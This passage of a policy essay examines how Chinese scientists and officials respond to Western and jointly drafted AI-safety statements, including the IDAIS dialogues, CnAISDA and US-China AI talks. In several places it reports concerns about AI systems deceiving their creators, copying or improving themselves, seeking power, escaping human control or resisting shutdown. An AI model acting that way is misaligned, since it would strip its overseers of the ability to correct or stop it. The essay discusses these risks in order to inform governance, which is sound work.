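On 12 September 2026 Amodei published another essay, this time calling on the AI industry to slow down. He wrote that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, but he wanted the United States to extend its lead first. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. He expected these measures, if carried out well, to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly".

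The containment reading of this essay is correct, at least about the first stage of the plan, because Amodei said that he wanted to hold China back.

The reaction was quick. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper known for its nationalism, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its Chinese-language commentary was more nuanced. The writer accepted that rapid progress in AI had created a real danger of losing control, and called this a problem for all of humanity, but objected to the order of Amodei's plan, in which the United States would first cut off China's supplies and then negotiate a joint slowdown from a stronger position.

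Chinese experts also alleged a commercial motive. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian argued that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Xiao is a vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan leads, and Xue had joined Senator Sanders's meeting on existential risk five months earlier. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said companies gain political importance and higher valuations by making AI sound dangerous. Liu still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously.

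The anger extended beyond officials and state newspapers. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that went viral that week. He wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive. Liu expected AI to match him at his own job within a year, and felt he had to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. But he feared most that a few American companies would own the technology. Zhang thinks that many Chinese observers look for a coordinated plot or a business motive, and so underestimate how sincerely some Americans believe their own warnings.

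If that mood lasts, signing an American text will be riskier for a Chinese scientist than it was in 2023. By the reasoning in the worked example above, a signature would be better evidence to Americans that the signer is worried. It would also be less persuasive to Chinese developers, whom a Chinese signer is best placed to influence.

### The warning, the slowdown or the sender

Chinese officials do not object to warnings about AI as such. On the same weekend as Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published one of his own. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen named six main risks. According to SCSP, the first was to political security, for example from hostile forces that use fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data, better monitoring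 and more home-grown technology, but not slower development.

This warning differed from Zeng's. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an official can speak often about AI *anquan* and mainly mean threats to the Party. SCSP judges that the Chinese experts who work on loss of control have much less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries. The journal Qiushi's November warning about human survival was closer to Zeng's concern.

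A more serious objection applies whoever calls for a slowdown. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in September that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. A government that trusts such measures has little reason to hold back its own industry. Zeng would reply that a superintelligence might not let anyone shut it down. A Chinese author demanding a slowdown would have to win the same argument about what the technology can do.

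Yet a call to slow down does not by itself provoke an accusation of containment. The Superintelligence Statement was also American and demanded far more than a slowdown, but Global Times reprinted the People's Daily interview in which Zeng discussed it on its Chinese website. Eight months later, Global Times attacked Amodei. Both calls for restraint were American, so neither American authorship nor the demand for restraint can explain the change.

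Amodei asked for measures against China, and he runs a company that competes with Chinese developers. He ran the same company in January, when his essay was covered favourably and many Chinese outlets had removed its passages about China. This suggests that the measures mattered more than the company. But timing may explain part of the difference in how the January and September essays were received. The September essay appeared days after American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet. The January coverage also came mostly from technology media, not state newspapers.

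The case against signing is therefore strong for some Western texts and weak for others. The three statements described at the start have no clause against China, and none is a petition to the American government. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI company employees, is harder for a Chinese scientist to sign. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet, but wanted the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. This request is milder than a ban on superintelligence and does not single out China. But a scientist in Beijing who endorsed it would be petitioning the government that restricts China's access to chips, alongside Amodei, who signed it six weeks before he asked that government to tighten those restrictions.

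## The case for signing only what Chinese scientists help to write

Chinese scientists could take a middle position and sign only those warnings about AI that they help to write. The main attraction is that they could object to a clause before anyone signs it, whereas someone invited to sign a finished American text can only accept or refuse. Shared drafting would also largely remove the charge of foreign authorship. It should produce more specific commitments too, because a few dozen experts who meet for several days can agree on details that thousands of strangers online cannot.

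No prominent Chinese scientist seems to have adopted this as a rule. Xue Lan comes closest in practice, having signed three jointly written statements, with no confirmed signature on a Western-initiated text. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has applied similar reasoning to governments. Quoted in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai favours reciprocal exchanges on AI safety but does not think China would accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

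Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin co-founded IDAIS in 2023, and two years later both signed the Superintelligence Statement, which was started in the West. Some Western organisers have also signed IDAIS statements. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed the first, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, signed the fourth.

### How the dialogues work

Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the series with different partners. Its partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. Computer scientists and governance experts discuss the risks for a few days, then draft and sign a statement.

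They also take the results to people with power. In Beijing, the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives. In Venice, they developed the text and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to the FAR.AI release *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. In July 2025, around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that the official summary does not specify which risks they discussed.

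### The five statements

| Meeting | Main concern | What the signers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, shutdown of systems that cross red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | A ban on systems with certain dangerous abilities |
| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
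| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Safety checks by developers, verifiable global red lines, research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Testing and delayed release of dangerous models, access controls, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, includes the Oxford statement in English and Chinese. The signers believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", which is close to the Extinction statement. But they also listed remedies, such as requiring leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

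They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres. This resembles the Pause letter's recommendation on computing power, but it is harder to see as an extension of American chip controls because it applies to every government and Yao, Zhang and Yi Zeng signed it. The Chinese version is slightly stricter than the English. In the English version, developers "should" satisfy regulators that their most advanced systems will not cross red lines, while in the Chinese version they must prove this to obtain approval.

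The Beijing signers' red lines would prohibit AI systems that can autonomously copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators, and systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. In one respect this is stricter than the Superintelligence Statement, since a system far weaker than superintelligence could cross one of these lines.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the joint statement in Beijing, as did ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. No head of a leading Chinese AI company is known to have signed either of the 2023 Western statements. Zhang's signature in Beijing also makes it somewhat more likely that he is the "Peng Zhang" whom the Future of Life Institute counted among the signers of its 2025 statement. But although a specific promise is easier to check than a vague one, signers won't necessarily find it easier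 to keep. Zhipu reportedly plans a "fully self-training" model, which is hard to reconcile with a red line against autonomous self-improvement unless people keep control of the process.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice text, sets out the most detailed procedures. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a quantitative analysis good enough to convince the scientific community that a system is safe. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. The Superintelligence Statement also requires scientific agreement, but does not specify who would judge it or how.

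The Venice signers also wanted research on verification, so that states could eventually check each other's declarations of large training runs through audits, software records or mechanisms built into chips. Verification would address a gap in the common-knowledge argument for signing. Americans can learn from a signature that a Chinese scientist is worried, but they would need verification to know that a Chinese company had stopped training.

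The Shanghai statement was more urgent than earlier IDAIS statements. Concordia AI points out that those had placed the dangers largely in the future, while the Shanghai signers thought some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control.

None of the five groups called for a six-month pause or a general ban on superintelligence. They wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, a requirement that could still stop a project. Russell said in 2023 that developers who could not do this "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." In practice, that requirement is close to Russell's mild interpretation of the Superintelligence Statement two years later.

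### A Western organiser and familiar names

Even with joint drafting, IDAIS has some Western influence. In 2024 the Safe AI Forum was a project of FAR.AI, an American AI safety non-profit, and CHAI and FAR.AI had been partners in the first meeting. Only four of the 19 Oxford signatories worked at Chinese institutions, though 13 of the 25 in Beijing did. Critics could call IDAIS a Western project with Chinese guests, but they would struggle to accuse the Forum of protecting a company, as they accused Dario Amodei, because it takes no money from corporate AI labs. Public accounts credit the drafting to the participants as a group, so outsiders cannot tell how much of any text came from the Chinese side.

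The four Chinese signers in Oxford all signed again in Beijing and Venice, and two of them, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, also signed in London. These repeat signatures are weak evidence that concern is spreading in China. New signers are better evidence, such as Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, who signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, who signed in Shanghai.

### Did agreement narrow the demands?

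A group that needs everyone's consent may leave out whatever its members disagree about. The London text gives this objection some support. It is mainly about what criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors could do with AI. The signers warned that within a year, people with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They mentioned loss of control once, near the end, among the "broader set of risks ahead". They mostly discussed when developers should release powerful models and who should have access to them, whereas the signers in Beijing had wanted nobody to develop certain systems at all.

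One of the Oxford statement's figures had already become vaguer in Venice. The Oxford signers wanted governments to match the companies' commitment of one third, but the official Venice text asks only for research funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI spending. The copy in Noema Magazine, which Gardels presented as the full recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, still has "a third", possibly because it comes from an earlier draft.

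But the demands did not shrink steadily. The Shanghai statement, issued only nine months before the London one, was mainly about AI deceiving people and escaping their control. The London statement had a narrower subject, but its signers made strict demands. According to the full text on the website of Tsinghua University's AIR, they wanted developers and governments to agree on thresholds for testing and delayed release, and to put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They thought delays were especially important for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall those after release.

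That would burden China's industry in particular, since Chinese companies are among the leading developers of downloadable models. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and IDAIS signer, had publicly defended the safety of such models against Bengio's warnings in February 2025. Because Yao and Zhang endorsed a measure that would burden Chinese companies, the reasoning in the worked example above implies that their London signatures are better evidence of concern than signatures on a text that placed no burden on China.

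The narrower subject may reflect politics. In May 2026, a month after the London meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks between the United States and China would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Rival governments can agree about terrorists without admitting that their own companies' systems might escape control. But scientists who thought cyberattacks were the most urgent danger could have written the same thing. The London text supports the worry that consensus narrows the subject, but not that it weakens the measures.

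### What moves Chinese policy

Neither kind of statement affects policy much unless somebody in government acts on it. The best-documented case is the creation of CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, reconstructs it from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. The study concludes that prominent Chinese figures made AI safety legitimate as a possible policy priority, though one that ranked below economic growth, by signing the Extinction statement and attending the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

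This is the strongest evidence that signing a Western text did some good in China. But the study credits the two events together, and Bletchley's influence is easier to trace. At the summit, China joined Britain, the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries in a declaration on AI risk. Britain and the United States also announced the first government AI safety institutes there, which gave Chinese experts a model to copy. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Tegmark brought up a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role, before CnAISDA brought existing institutions together in February 2025.

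The jointly written statements had a more visible influence, because some wording in CnAISDA's launch document resembles the Venice text. Both documents mention cooperation "despite geopolitical tensions", scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and early-warning thresholds for the most dangerous systems. Coincidence is unlikely, especially as Yao, Xue and Zeng signed in Venice and help lead CnAISDA. But this means only that the same people carried their ideas from one document into another, not that they persuaded sceptical officials. The Chinese version of the launch document also omits the thresholds and refers only to giving early warning of dangerous systems.

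CnAISDA has limited power. When Singer and colleagues studied it, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, did not test models, and had an English-only website. They thought the government had backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. An official from China's main economic planning agency publicly confirmed the government's support in July 2025, according to Concordia AI, but that support did not amount to regulation. Zhang Ya-Qin went further in Venice, saying that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements to write policies and regulations. As a co-founder he has reason to think so, and he did not name a specific rule.

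China's experience with climate policy suggests that foreign pressure matters less than domestic evidence. Chan (2026) recalls in *How China became climate-pilled* that China long resisted binding limits on emissions, and that some Chinese commentators called climate change a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold back the country's development. The view that AI safety is a way to contain China is very similar. Chan thinks attitudes began to change after 12 government agencies spent four years studying the effects of climate change on China. They reported in 2006 that worsening droughts and other changes already threatened the country's food supply. After 2011, when clean technology became a core part of the national five-year plan, the conspiracy talk stopped, possibly with help from censors.

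Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers must see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. He thinks they can take large-scale risks seriously without expecting superintelligence soon. Patience will also be needed, as it was on climate. A year after the 2006 report, President Hu Jintao was still telling rich countries to cut emissions first.

But the parallel is imperfect. Clean technology gave China a huge export industry and more secure energy, whereas slowing AI would hold back an industry it wants to expand. Droughts had already harmed China, while loss of control over AI remains mostly a forecast. If Chan is right, even a jointly written statement may be too foreign, and Chinese scientists could do more by testing Chinese models and showing officials the results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory began doing something like this in July 2025, when it published a risk analysis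 of 18 leading models that covered deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons.

The Party's own channels seem to matter more than any public letter. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI. The official summary of the session called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Three months later Zheng warned publicly that self-improving AI could exceed human control. Concordia AI had no record of earlier public comments from him on such risks.

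The same three measures appear in Qiushi's article of 16 November 2026, which warned of a threat to human survival. The writer thought the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and cited President Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026 as authority, not any scientists' statement. The article also criticised export controls and recommended starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. Years of warnings from scientists may have helped to make such an article possible, but the documented influence on it came from the Party leadership.

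The talks between the two governments are even harder to connect to a statement. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue in May 2026, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first one in September as part of trade negotiations. Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is no evidence that either leader accepted the Superintelligence Statement's case for a ban, because the White House said the leaders had simply agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

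When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said they did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This builds on a 2024 agreement about human control of nuclear weapons.

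Long-running unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University on AI and national security are a more plausible influence on the military agreement than any of the public statements. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits such talks with helping governments find common ground, although Brookings is not a neutral judge of its own work. The only known connection between the public statements and the 2026 talks is that the statements came first.

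The official agenda does not yet include the scientists' main demand. In an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Yao, Zhang and Zeng had signed a statement in Oxford three years earlier that answered that question in detail.
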